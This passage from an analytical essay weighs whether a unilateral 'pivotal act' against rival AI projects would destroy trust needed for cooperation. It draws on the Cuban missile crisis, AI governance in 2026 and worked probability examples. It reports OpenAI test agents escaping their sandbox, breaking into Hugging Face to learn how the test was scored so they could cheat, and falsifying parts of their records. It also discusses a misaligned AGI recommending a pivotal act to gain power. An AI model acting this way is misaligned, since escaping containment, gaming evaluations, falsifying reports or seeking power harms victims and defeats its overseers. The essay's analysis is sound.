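In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On the night of the 27th, the president's brother Robert Kennedy met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) that Kennedy said an unarmed American reconnaissance plane had just been shot down over Cuba and the military wanted permission to shoot back. Kennedy also assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey, provided that Moscow kept this secret. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the assurance a "hedged promise". The next day, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

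Khrushchev tried to get the deal confirmed in writing, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2022). *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) reports that Kennedy returned his letter, preferring to keep the exchange oral and confidential. The Soviet Union kept withdrawing its missiles anyway, and the American missiles left Turkey by the following April. The surviving American officials who knew about the deal did not fully acknowledge it until 1989, according to the National Security Archive.

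The United States could check most of what it had been promised. Its aircraft photographed the Cuban sites, and its sailors counted missiles on the decks of departing Soviet vessels. Khrushchev could not check a promise about what the Americans would do months later, so he had to trust an enemy to keep it.

A defender could reasonably see the Cuban missile crisis as support for the reply. In April 1961 the United States backed the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and publicly denied its part. Eighteen months later, Khrushchev still accepted American assurances about Turkey and a pledge not to invade Cuba. An exposed covert attempt had therefore not ruled out a deal in a much more dangerous crisis.

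But the Bay of Pigs invasion had also helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis, since Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba from another invasion. Washington's promise to remove its missiles from Turkey did not require much trust, because they were obsolete and Moscow could have revealed the deal if Washington broke it. Some historians think Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw before he heard about the promise. The case suggests that enemies can cooperate with very little trust when both fear war, but not that they can cooperate with none.

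### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, some of its AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was an accident, and nobody was trying to stop rival projects, but companies still had to decide whom to believe about an out-of-control AI.

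*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team noticed early signs in late May, when it saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant these signs were.

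Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without identifying the attacker. According to The Decoder, the company contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data.

Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and both companies had found the same outside account in their investigations. OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Because the evidence matched, Hugging Face did not have to take OpenAI's word about whose agents were involved, but the two companies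 had to share confidential findings to discover the match.

OpenAI's motives were harder to check. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day of the announcement that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies still gave different accounts then of how the agents had got in. Delangue had some evidence, but he could not have ruled out malice so quickly without trusting OpenAI to some extent.

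The AI researcher Timnit Gebru was less charitable, calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed the incident (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes social media users who dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt, which the columnist thought was ridiculous. Some people doubted a company's admission that it had lost control of its AI, even with a victim to confirm the attack.

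Hugging Face also needed help analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. This fits the reply well, because the company used whatever worked and did not have to trust an outside provider with its data. But the commercial models would have been more useful if their owners had approved Hugging Face as a trusted user before the attack. OpenAI did so only afterwards.

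### What stopped, and who could check

OpenAI halted the test and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company also cited early evidence that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might have critical hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

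Other companies did not treat the incident as a reason for everyone to stop. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Distrust of China remained a reason to keep going even after a visible AI emergency.

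| Question | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents broke in? | Matching credentials and an outside account | Very little |
| Did anyone at OpenAI intend it? | About 1,300 agent transcripts, which investigators saw later | OpenAI's word in July |
| Had OpenAI contained its agents? | Hugging Face's records of its own systems | OpenAI's account of its internal systems |
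| Did OpenAI pause training? | Nothing in the outside investigation, which did not cover this | OpenAI's announcement |

The investigators, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope and could remove confidential information, but the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report. Because they had so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, OpenAI's agents had falsified some of the record on a small scale.

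They published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. OpenAI's agents had taken less than 13 hours to get from one compromised part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several computer clusters. The investigation helped people understand the attack but came far too late to help anyone respond to it.

The investigation also depended on goodwill. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their edits.

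If OpenAI had been caught a year earlier trying to disable a competitor, the matching credentials would still have identified its agents. But Hugging Face would have had good reason to suspect a deliberate attack and to refuse to share its findings until the police had investigated. That could have delayed the response by days, even though OpenAI's explanation was true.

### Which crises the reply covers

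The reply is most convincing for a crisis that develops over months, produces visible evidence and calls for measures that others can verify, such as closing known data centres. Governments would have time to send inspectors, so an earlier scandal might make little difference. In a fast crisis, people have to rely more on trust because they can't check what they are told. A government could use force against a dangerous system without trusting anyone, but it might need a laboratory's help to find the system.

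Automatic rules could reduce the need for trust. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Competing laboratories could adopt a similar rule for one another's alerts, but they would have to agree on it and install the monitoring before a crisis. An exposed pivotal act would make that agreement harder to reach.

The evidence does not show how many AI crises would be slow and verifiable. Suppose a quarter would be, and lost trust does no harm in those but its full harm in the rest. In the worked example, *q₁* would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, and the trust cost would fall from 0.10 to 0.075. An attempt would then need a 33% chance of success, rather than 37%, to be worthwhile.

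## Whether cooperation would fail anyway

Trust is useful to safety-minded actors mainly because it helps them achieve things with other people. If governments and rival laboratories were never going to restrain AI development in time, losing their trust would not reduce anyone's chance of being saved. This reply deserves the closest check because it was the only one that reversed the result of the worked example.

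The reply that cooperation would fail anyway combines two claims. The first is that cooperation is unlikely to work, which would make *q₀*, the world's prospects under restraint, low. The second is that an exposed attempt would not make cooperation any less likely, which would keep *q₁*, the prospects after an exposed failure, close to *q₀*. The second does not follow from the first, because an exposed attempt could still reduce an already low chance of cooperation. Most of what defenders have written supports only the first claim.

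### The ban that governments had not passed

Critch expected outsiders to help regulate AI once they had seen what it could do. Wentworth's counterexample was gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens. Governments had ideas for regulating this research and had seen what it could do. In 2011, for instance, researchers announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. Yet in 2022 the world still had no ban. Wentworth asked why a demonstration of AI's powers should bring governments together when demonstrations of what pathogen research could do had not.

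He admitted that the comparison with gain-of-function research was imperfect, but he thought the differences made AI the harder case. People know what a plague looks like, whereas the central problems in AI are hard to notice. AI development is also driven by a giant economic incentive that gain-of-function research lacks.

Another commenter suspected that governments have a stronger motive to regulate AI, because a dangerous virus mostly threatens individuals, while an AI that could convincingly overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, and states try to survive. Somebody objected that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would do much more. The commenter's point still has some force, because officials who feared for their own power would not need much foresight or altruism to act, though they might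 act by taking the AI for themselves.

Yudkowsky called Critch's idea of giving humanity emergency shutdown powers obviously impossible in real life, and challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first, since "that should be vastly simpler". One participant had heard people talk about trying this as practice for banning dangerous AI, but vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity experts saw easier ways to make progress.

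In a later follow-up to his comment, Wentworth wrote that, given the past year's events, he should probably lose some credit as a forecaster, though not necessarily much. There was still no ban on research into more capable AI, and he did not expect one. But the world had moved at least marginally closer to governments stopping such work.

### Gain-of-function policy now

The US government has since taken a partial step in this direction. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. This is defined as work that could have serious consequences for society and that makes a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts, among other outcomes. Scientists and institutions that fail to report such work can lose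 federal life-science funding for up to five years. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

The ban does not meet Yudkowsky's challenge. It applies only to federal money, and the U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work by American organisations would take new legislation. It only encourages other countries to stop. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, officials planned to implement the policy in mid-November, and the American Society for Microbiology warned that its broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that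 even some scientists who want tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. The ban also came roughly 15 years after the ferret experiments, and after a pandemic that many people suspect began in a laboratory, and AI developers may not give governments that long to act.

The policy's definition also includes the creation of mirror organisms, which counts more heavily against Wentworth. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had been working towards them, warned that such microbes might evade immune systems and spread unchecked. Nineteen months later, the US government acted on the warning, without any demonstration or disaster, and refused to fund anyone to create them.

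Mirror life had few commercial backers, so restricting it was much easier than restricting AI would be. But the case is still relevant to trust, because governments had only the scientists' word and reasoning to go on. It probably helped that some of those scientists were arguing against their own research. They would have been less persuasive if one of them had just been caught releasing an engineered microbe in the belief that it would benefit the public.

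### The fire-department comparison

Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended pivotal acts against the complaint that it is odd for someone to make decisions that hugely affect humanity without giving humanity a say. He replied that seeming odd matters very little compared with the death of every human being. He wrote that a fire department isn't a government, and that it should sometimes put out the fire before asking for everyone's input, rather than hold a vote on the method while the building burns. He limited this argument to threats that would kill everyone in the near future. He considered curing cancer and ending hunger urgent too, but did not think they justified skipping the vote.

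Courts sometimes take a similar view. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California ruled that an official who had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading through San Francisco did not have to compensate the owner.

In that case, however, everyone could see the fire. A fire department also has authority the public gave it in advance, along with money, training and a chief whom the city can dismiss. No AI company has anything comparable. The comparison is therefore a better argument for creating an emergency authority beforehand than for acting without one, and Bensinger said it was compatible with involving governments. It also leaves out the loss of trust, because a fire crew that fails does not usually cause the neighbours to turn away every other crew.

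Bensinger expects that as computing power becomes cheaper and training methods improve, somebody will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on an ordinary personal computer. He then asked what would prevent this if no pivotal act did.

The critic he was debating answered that governments and large companies would stay well ahead of individuals, and could contain a dangerous AI by exposing its plans and denying it resources. The critic cited the small number of countries with nuclear weapons and American limits on selling advanced chips to China as evidence that governments can be competent. But the critic conceded that they would be much more open to a dramatic pivotal act if a single laboratory were close to an AGI that could destroy the world. The two disagreed at least as much about how AI will develop as about whether governments can cooperate.

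### Governments and AI in 2026

Recent American statements give the defender plenty of support. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

Ten days earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety promoted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. The declaration contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it calls for outside testing only "where appropriate". CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the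 United States or China, so the declaration cannot restrain a race between them.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. A signatory that later attempted a pivotal act would already have publicly rejected the reasoning behind it.

Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally is also discouraging, but a lab that will not pause alone may still be willing to pause if its rivals do too.

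There are also reasons to doubt the companies' enthusiasm for restraint. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, which Axios reported, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

The US government has been more willing to act on AI than its statements suggest. According to Görgen's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), a June executive order took a frontier model off the world market and scheduled a process for reviewing new models before release. Görgen, a policy specialist in the Brazilian government, disapproves, partly because no legislature voted on it. But an administration that dislikes regulation intervened forcefully once it saw a threat to national security.

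The heads of three leading laboratories also published proposals that summer, within five weeks of one another, and Görgen compares them. Amodei wants outside testers to examine every model above a certain size and a regulator to have the power to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants laboratories to show their models to an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Altman wants an international forum, led by Washington, that would give countries access to the technology only if they followed its standards. These plans would leave American companies and officials with most of the influence, and none would halt development. Still, each would give outsiders a say in what the laboratories may do.

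In July, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit China to anything, but it makes Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" a little less certain. Also in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

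Some people building AI are also asking for limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Voters would probably accept a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only 8% of American adults thought AI was developing too slowly, while about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. Around eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China, the administration's main reason for not slowing down. Support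 for a complete halt is weaker. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Despite the speeches and polls, a binding deal between the United States and China still looks unlikely in the next few years. But hardly any government was discussing these questions when Wentworth made his argument in 2022, and several are now competing to write the rules. The record is a reason for pessimism about cooperation, but not for treating the chance as zero.

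### Plans for a slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, wants laboratories to disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy a model. He admitted that the intended audience probably would not listen.

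People who oppose an international agreement today because they doubt the danger might support one after a bad enough incident. One sceptic who commented online did not expect the emergency that the plan assumes, but listed what would persuade them to support an agreement. The list included economic growth above 10% a year because of AI, and an AI agent that escaped its controls and copied itself onto other systems.

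MIRI's own technical governance team has made a stricter and more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely, possibly for decades. The team thinks that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It therefore wants worldwide enforcement.

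The main rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a new model:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its developer could not train a similar model under the agreement. People could keep using existing models.

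Governments could check compliance because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and the coalition would track new chips as factories produced them. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

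A rough calculation helps explain the limit. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them would need about two years to complete a banned run, but only a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations. Small illegal runs could therefore escape notice, but big ones would be very slow.

This protection would weaken as training methods improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After about two and a half years at that rate, one chip could do what takes 16 today, and Bensinger's personal computer would eventually become dangerous. The agreement would therefore also prohibit some AI research. MIRI's team thinks this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens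 of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors would make sure approved training runs used only known methods.

If a country or company still tried to build superintelligence, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. This last resort resembles a pivotal act, but many states would have accepted the agreement's rules beforehand, and the target would know what it had to do to avoid being stopped.

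The plan could fail if a government ran a secret project, or if new methods needed so little computing power that counting chips became pointless. MIRI's team also concedes that the political will does not exist, and suggests starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. MIRI has answered much of the technical case against cooperation, and the remaining doubt is mostly about politics.

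### What exposure would change

The agreement's design gives the defender a good argument for the second claim. MIRI's team assumes that the United States and China distrust each other, and relies on inspection to compensate. In the team's view, the obstacle is too little concern about superintelligence. If governments refuse to cooperate because they are not worried, losing their trust changes nothing.

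But inspection would itself require trust. Although inspectors can establish that a rival is keeping its promise to pause, they can't easily establish that nobody will use what they learn for an attack. Each country would have to reveal where its chips are, admit foreign inspectors and perhaps install monitoring devices on the chips. If an American laboratory had recently tried to disable AI projects abroad, Chinese officials could reasonably see the register of chips as a list of targets, and the devices as a way to switch the chips off.

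How much an exposed attempt matters depends on why cooperation would fail. If the profits from AI are too large to give up, or if nobody can detect secret projects, the attempt makes little difference. If each government expects the other to cheat, the attempt deepens that distrust. It could therefore strengthen Bessent's objection to a pause by giving China another reason to keep going.

An exposed attempt could raise or lower concern about the danger. Suspicion of virologists helped build support for restricting gain-of-function research, so a scandal at an AI company might likewise help politicians who want to restrict AI at home, which would be a real gain for safety. An international agreement, however, requires foreign governments to believe that the country proposing it is not seeking an advantage. It also requires people to explain why superintelligence is dangerous, and an exposed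 attempt would discredit many of those best able to do so.

This shows that an exposed attempt could reduce even a small chance that cooperation succeeds, but it doesn't show by how much.

### How poor the outlook would have to be

The earlier comparison of replies lowered *q₀* from 0.3 to 0.1 and left *q₁* at 0.1. That gave the defender both claims at once, because it removed the trust cost entirely. To test the first claim alone, suppose that an exposed failure always destroys the same share of the world's prospects. In the original example *q₁* was a third of *q₀*. If it stays at a third and the other values do not change, the attempt is better than restraint only if

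**0.1(0.6 − *q₀*) > 0.5(*q₀* − *q₀*/3) + 0.2*q₀***

The left-hand side is 0.06 − 0.1*q₀*, and the right-hand side is about 0.533*q₀*. The attempt is therefore the better option only if 0.06 > 0.633*q₀*, or *q₀* is below about 9.5%.

| World's prospects under restraint (*q₀*) | Gain from success | Trust cost | Catastrophe cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.060 | −0.130 |
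| 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.030 | −0.035 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.010 | +0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.003 | 0.002 | +0.054 |

The second claim changes the break-even point considerably. If exposure did no harm, the attempt would be the better choice whenever *q₀* was below 20%. If exposure destroyed every remaining chance, *q₀* would have to be below 7.5%. A defender therefore has to show more than that cooperation will probably fail. Even at a pessimistic *q₀* of 15%, restraint is the better choice unless exposure would do very little damage.

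The break-even point also depends on the actor's chance of success. If that chance were 30% instead of 10%, and the other outcomes kept the same proportions to one another, the attempt would be the better choice whenever *q₀* was below about 25%. At 5%, *q₀* would have to be below about 4.9%. In this example, an actor should go ahead only if it thinks the world's chance of a good outcome without the attempt is roughly equal to or lower than the attempt's chance of success. These figures all assume that *v*, the chance that a success leads to a lasting good outcome, is 0.6, which may be too high for a world too divided to cooperate.

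An actor who is unsure about *q₀* should use its average estimate. If it thinks there is an even chance that Yudkowsky is right and *q₀* is 2%, or that *q₀* is 30%, the average is 16%, so it should not attempt a pivotal act. The reply supports an attempt only if the actor is confident that cooperation is nearly hopeless, and the events of 2025 and 2026 make that confidence harder to justify.

### Cooperation without a treaty

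Much of what governments and companies are discussing falls short of a worldwide ban but might still help, although defenders of pivotal acts often write as if cooperation must either produce a ban or achieve nothing. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), participants in talks in Paris supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. These measures would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but they might help a laboratory notice that its model was deceiving it, or persuade several laboratories to slow down long enough to fix a fault.

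Yudkowsky would answer that delay only postpones the disaster. An extra two years will probably not save anybody if making AI safe takes decades of work, but it could be decisive if researchers are close to a solution or AI can help them find one. The value of partial cooperation therefore depends on how hard the technical problem is, which neither side can settle by arguing about politics.

Illustrative figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of an enforced worldwide agreement is only 5%:

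| What governments and companies achieve | Probability | Chance of a lasting good outcome | Contribution to *q₀* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced worldwide agreement | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| Partial cooperation | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.113 |
| Almost no cooperation | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.173 |

Here *q₀* is about 17%, well above the break-even point of 9.5%, and most of it comes from partial cooperation. Attempting a pivotal act could therefore be a mistake even if a defender is right that the odds against a treaty are 20 to 1.

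If partial cooperation left the world with the same 5% chance of a good outcome as no cooperation, *q₀* would fall to about 8% and the attempt would be slightly better than restraint. But if partial cooperation raised the chance of a good outcome to just 8%, that would be enough to make restraint better again.

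## Whether willingness only in an emergency avoids the cost

A defender of pivotal acts can argue for keeping the option of one without planning it. On this view, most of the loss of trust comes from founding organisations around the idea, recruiting for it and advertising it. An actor could do none of that and cooperate in good faith, yet still act if it found itself able to prevent a catastrophe that nobody else would prevent.

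### A norm for actors who stumble into the position

The writer Scott Alexander proposed a version of this in an online discussion. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he thought that if a laboratory happened to be able to destroy all competing AI projects, maybe it should, and he suggested spreading that norm among good people who care about humanity's future.

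Alexander first argues that being in that position would give the laboratory new information. Its AI would be extremely capable, so its competitors would probably be close behind. Regulation would also have proved too weak, since it had not stopped the laboratory itself. In terms of the worked example, *q₀* (the world's prospects under restraint) might be 0.3 today but only 0.05 once a laboratory is in position. An actor could therefore support the cooperative route now and abandon it later without contradicting itself.

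A commenter doubted that the discovery would be so informative, because an AI might be able to disable rival projects just by being good at hacking, and anyone paying attention would have known long before then that regulation was weak. Events in 2026 support the first point. Governments and companies kept discussing limits for months after OpenAI reported early signs of critical hacking abilities in Astra. A laboratory could reach the position while *q₀* was still well above 0.05.

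Alexander also argued that the norm need not make anyone race, because people who want power for themselves will ignore it and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. In the two-laboratory model in *Claim*, a laboratory values its own friendly AI at 1 and its rival's at 0.5, so if the rival is racing, racing too is worth −0.30 and holding back −0.40. If it valued both at 1, each choice would be worth −0.20, and it would have no reason to race. But if it valued the rival's at 0.9, racing would still be better, at −0.22 against −0.24 for holding back. Alexander's argument therefore works only if safety-minded actors are almost indifferent to which of them wins.

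Demis Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and then use the lead to make it safe, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*. Kokotajlo said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever started OpenAI because they feared Hassabis would become a dictator. In 2017 Musk asked for majority ownership and full control of a new for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) recounts that the other founders refused because this would have given him unilateral control of the technology. According to Futurism, Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk against any arrangement that would let him make himself a dictator. They objected to the power he would have, whatever he intended to do with it.

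### What outsiders expect

Others can guess what an actor would do in an emergency even if it says nothing about emergencies. In February 2026, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors not to use it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" during a war if it felt somebody was crossing its red lines.

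Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and could neither see nor control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court still ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the design of its AI (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

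A month earlier, a judge in California had found a parallel designation to be unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Anthropic has asked for a rehearing of the case it lost. The stated fear may therefore have been partly a pretext, but Anthropic still lost the contracts. A laboratory whose staff were known to favour pivotal acts in emergencies would give officials a much better reason or excuse for such a designation.

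Critch expects departing staff to reveal even a willingness limited to emergencies. Private messages can also surface in court. Emails between OpenAI's founders became public during Musk's lawsuit against the company, seven years after they were sent. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes how much suspicion they contained.

Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the side effects come from being an institution "aiming or willing" to carry out a pivotal act, so his objection covers Alexander's norm as well as deliberate plans. He told Wentworth in the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that the act "can't come out of a vacuum".

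Foreign governments might not wait for evidence of a rival's intentions before acting against it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable a rival's project if it threatens to produce vastly more powerful AI, since they would be in danger whether the rival lost control of the AI or kept it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also names fear of either outcome as a possible motive for sabotage. A promise to act only in an emergency would do little to reassure a government that reasoned this way.

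However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if each side can derail the other's project, fear of sabotage will slow both down. This gives the defender a partial answer to Critch, who expects fear to make laboratories more desperate. But the argument concerns states that can retaliate, and a company facing a willing rival usually can't. The paper also warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if projects grew so secure that only missile strikes could stop them.

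### Acting without a plan

An actor that refuses to plan has less to hide, but would probably perform the act worse. It might have only days to choose a method, check its AI and predict how governments would respond. In the version of the worked example where *q₀* is 0.05 and an exposed failure reduces that to a third, an attempt with a 10% chance of success has a net gain of 0.028. If poor preparation halved the chance of success to 5%, with the other outcomes in the same proportions, the gain would disappear.

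Alexander agreed that rushing into a pivotal act without being sure of the AI would be very dangerous. He thought a team could weigh that danger against the danger of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get this systematically wrong. One reason is that a team with a brief lead would feel pressure to use it before losing it, as Critch warned. Another is that if several teams faced the same choice, the first to act would tend to be the one that most overrated its own AI, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

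The actor might also lose its nerve. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay about what supporters of a race to AGI would do after winning, uses the example of the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Attacking Moscow could in theory have preserved that monopoly, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured it, but it was never going to happen. The essay predicts that governments with a lead in AI will also choose some easier stopgap. Such an actor would lose trust for being willing to carry out a pivotal act, even though it would never do so.

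Another participant in Alexander's discussion wanted AI developers to take pivotal acts more seriously, and sooner. The participant argued that nuclear deterrence was also an extreme strategy when it was new, and that the responsible thing is for the major players to analyse such strategies and discuss them with one another. Discussing them openly would be more honest than quiet willingness and would probably produce better plans, and every rival would also know what to expect.

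### Whether the AI would decide for its makers

A commenter on Critch's second post thought that a laboratory's attitude before it had AGI would hardly matter, because by the time a pivotal act was possible, the laboratory would have an AGI to explain what would work. An aligned AGI, meaning one with the aims its makers should want, would persuade reluctant makers to carry out a necessary act and dissuade reckless makers from a foolish one.

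Even if this argument is right, it applies only once the AGI exists, and most of the harm Critch describes comes earlier, while rivals are deciding whether to share information and how fast to go. The argument does help the defender somewhat, because rivals who already expected any aligned AGI to act would learn less from discovering that one laboratory was willing to attempt a pivotal act.

The makers would also have to know that the AGI was aligned, and a recommendation to disable every competitor should make them doubt it. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that it is. Suppose also that an aligned AGI would recommend a pivotal act 30% of the time, and a misaligned one 90% of the time, because it would gain power. The overall chance of a recommendation is then

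0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

Suppose an AGI's makers think there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned, and that a misaligned AGI would recommend a pivotal act 90% of the time and an aligned one 30% of the time. If the AGI recommends the act, they should raise their estimate that it is misaligned to about 43%. If it advises against the act, they should lower the estimate to about 3%. These figures are invented, but as long as a misaligned AGI is more likely than an aligned one to recommend the act, its makers can more safely follow its advice against the act than its advice in favor.

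*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* also objects that asking the AGI for a way out is not a plan if its makers would refuse to carry out any workable option. The AGI might change their minds, but a laboratory that expects its own AI to talk it out of its scruples gives outsiders little reassurance.

### Government backing and Critch's two ideas

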